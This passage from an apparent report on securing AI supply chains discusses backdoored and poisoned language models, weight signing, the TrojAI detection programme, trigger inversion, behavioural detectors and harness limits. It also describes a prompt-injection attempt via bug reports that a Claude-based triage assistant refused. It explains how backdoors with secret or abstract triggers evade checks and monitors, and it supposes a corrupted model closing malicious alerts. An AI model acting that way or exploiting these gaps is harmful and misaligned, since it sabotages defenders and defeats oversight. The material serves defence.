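If a developer signed a model's weights, the signature would expose a file that an intruder had replaced on a download site, unless the intruder also had the signing key. It would not expose a backdoor already present when the developer signed the weights, as with the DAEMON Tools installer. Signing takes little effort, but it would not directly protect Merrow, which uses a hosted model.

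A developer who records the source, date and hash of every training document can find out which models learned from a website that is later discovered to be poisoned. The record won't identify the poison in advance. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 poisoned documents would have been about one in 620,000. Such records are also large and may reveal business secrets, so customers will probably have to trust the developer to search them.

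Protecting a model's weights means preventing both copying and tampering, two aims that are easy to confuse. Encryption and download limits make the weights harder to copy. To prevent tampering, the provider has to control who can replace the file, and its servers should recalculate the hash of the weights each time they load them. The provider can also require two people to approve a replacement, but this slows emergency replacements, and the attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October met the same requirement with two stolen identities.

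### Is it the promised model?

Merrow could test whether its provider has changed the model by sending it the same 500 old alerts every night and comparing the answers with earlier ones. If a change made the model misjudge 1% of ordinary alerts, the test would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one error. If the change affected only alerts that contain a secret marker, the test would not detect it. Language models may also answer the same question differently on different days, so Merrow would have to allow for some variation.

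For a stronger check, some processors can sign a statement of which program and data they have loaded. Merrow's software could refuse to send alerts until it received a statement with the expected hash. A matching hash would show that nobody had swapped the weights after a review. To rule out an edit like the one at xAI, the statement would also have to cover the standing instructions. The provider would need to publish a new hash for each change, and Merrow would have to trust the processor's maker. The main limitation is that the check would not detect a backdoor in the model the provider had promised.

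Merrow can get around this problem by checking some of the model's decisions. Its model reads 3,000 alerts a day, closes 2,970 and passes the other 30 to analysts. Suppose an intruder causes eight alerts and the model closes them all. If analysts review 30 closed alerts at random, they have about an 8% chance of seeing at least one of the eight. Reviewing 300 raises the chance to 57%, but the analysts then have 330 alerts to read each day instead of 30. A second provider's model could review all the closed alerts cheaply, but it could make the same mistakes if it had learned from the same poisoned source.

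### Searching the weights for a backdoor

The largest public effort to find backdoors in models was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency. It began in 2019, and its final report appeared in January 2026. Research teams were given models that others had trained and had to identify which contained a backdoor. Like a company that downloads a model, they had no control over the training. The organisers tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

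Weight analysis, one of two main methods Reese and colleagues describe, looks for statistical peculiarities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out.

In trigger inversion, arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, a tester looks for a small addition to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer in many different cases. With Merrow's alert model, the tester would search for a few words that make the model classify every malicious alert as harmless. Any such words may be the trigger.

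Searching for a trigger is much harder in language models. A trigger of five tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10^23 possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need ten million years to try them all. Real methods need far fewer attempts because they use the model's weights to guide the search. But an attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which leaves no fixed string to find. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

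Even after finding something suspicious, a tester may not be able to tell whether it is a planted trigger or a shortcut the model learned by accident. Removing a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary work is also an unsolved problem. The teams could weaken backdoors but could not be sure they had eliminated them.

### Watching what an agent does

A different approach monitors the model's behaviour rather than its weights. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) collected 1,198 records of agents doing tasks with six commercial and public models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the records came from agents with a simulated backdoor. A detector measured 51 features of each record, such as the time between steps and the number of files the agent read.

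| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the same model | 92.7% |
| Trained on one model, tested on another | 49.2% |
| Trained on all six and told which model it was watching | 90.6% |

Since half of the records had a backdoor, 49.2% is no better than guessing at random. The third result looks encouraging for companies that use several models, but it depends on knowing which model is running, and a provider can change the model without telling anyone.

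These rates probably overstate how well the method works. Sanna simulated the backdoors by putting malicious examples into the agent's instructions or replacing its tools, without altering any weights. The test also included a backdoored record only if at least two of its features were measurably unusual, which leaves out attacks that resemble normal work. A model that answers "harmless" instead of "malicious" still takes the same single step, so this kind of detector would have almost nothing to measure.

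If its error rate were the same on clean and corrupted records, a detector with 92.7% accuracy would also raise about 219 false alarms in 3,000 clean runs. A company that expected one real backdoor in several years would soon stop reading the alarms.

### Limits on the harness

Because neither inspection nor monitoring can reliably show that a model is uncompromised, the harness has to limit the damage a wrong answer can do. Datadog had an example of this in the same attack, when hackerbot-claw also posted two bug reports with hidden instructions for an assistant that sorts incoming reports using Anthropic's Claude. The assistant refused both times. Hamsen and colleagues found that even a successful manipulation would have given the attacker no sensitive secrets and no way to change the code.

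They don't recommend relying on the refusal. They cite estimates that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of manipulating Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance of manipulating the older Sonnet 4.5. Anyone can post a bug report, so an attacker can easily make many more attempts. If the attempts are independent, the success rate against Opus 4.6 is about 0.24% per attempt, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed about 91% of the time.

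One recommendation is to let the model read only one named file and write to only one other, keep secrets out of that step, and accept the model's answer only if it appears on a fixed list. These limits were designed for models manipulated by outsiders, but they work equally well against a corrupted model because the harness enforces them regardless of why the model misbehaves.

Merrow could also limit how many computers the harness isolates without a person's approval. At 20 an hour, a corrupted model would need 200 hours to disconnect all 4,000. The limit would also slow the response to a real worm that infects 500 machines in ten minutes, unless somebody is awake to approve more isolations. It would not help when the model wrongly leaves an intruder alone.

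### What the law requires of suppliers

Many of these measures depend on suppliers, who bear the costs while their customers get most of the benefit. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, addresses this by placing legal duties on manufacturers of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of a severe security incident, or of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product, must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within a month of that notification for an incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a flaw. It must also inform affected users. Most of the Act's other duties, including secure design, start in December 2027.

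The Act treats an incident as severe if, among other things, it could put malicious code into a product or a user's systems. OVHcloud's replaced files seem to qualify, if the Act covers a free tool that supports a paid service. The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after others raise the alarm. In the AOMEI case, which came too early for the Act to apply, the company was still saying it had found no breach more than five weeks after the first warning.

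The Act may cover only some hosted AI models. It covers remote processing that a manufacturer designs, or has others design, as a necessary part of its own product. It may therefore cover a security vendor's alert service but not the general model that the vendor rents from another company. Stand-alone online services come mainly under separate EU rules.

The United States has moved the other way. After SolarWinds, the government required companies that sold it software to attest that they followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on its own risk assessment, and may still ask for the attestation. Withdrawing the requirement is a smaller loss than it may appear, because a vendor in SolarWinds' position could have signed the attestation honestly,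 without knowing that SUNSPOT was on its build server.

In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's defences. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about the company's announcements after the attack, but let the commission proceed over a statement on SolarWinds' website that described its security practices. The commission dropped the rest of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again, so no court decided whether that statement was fraudulent.
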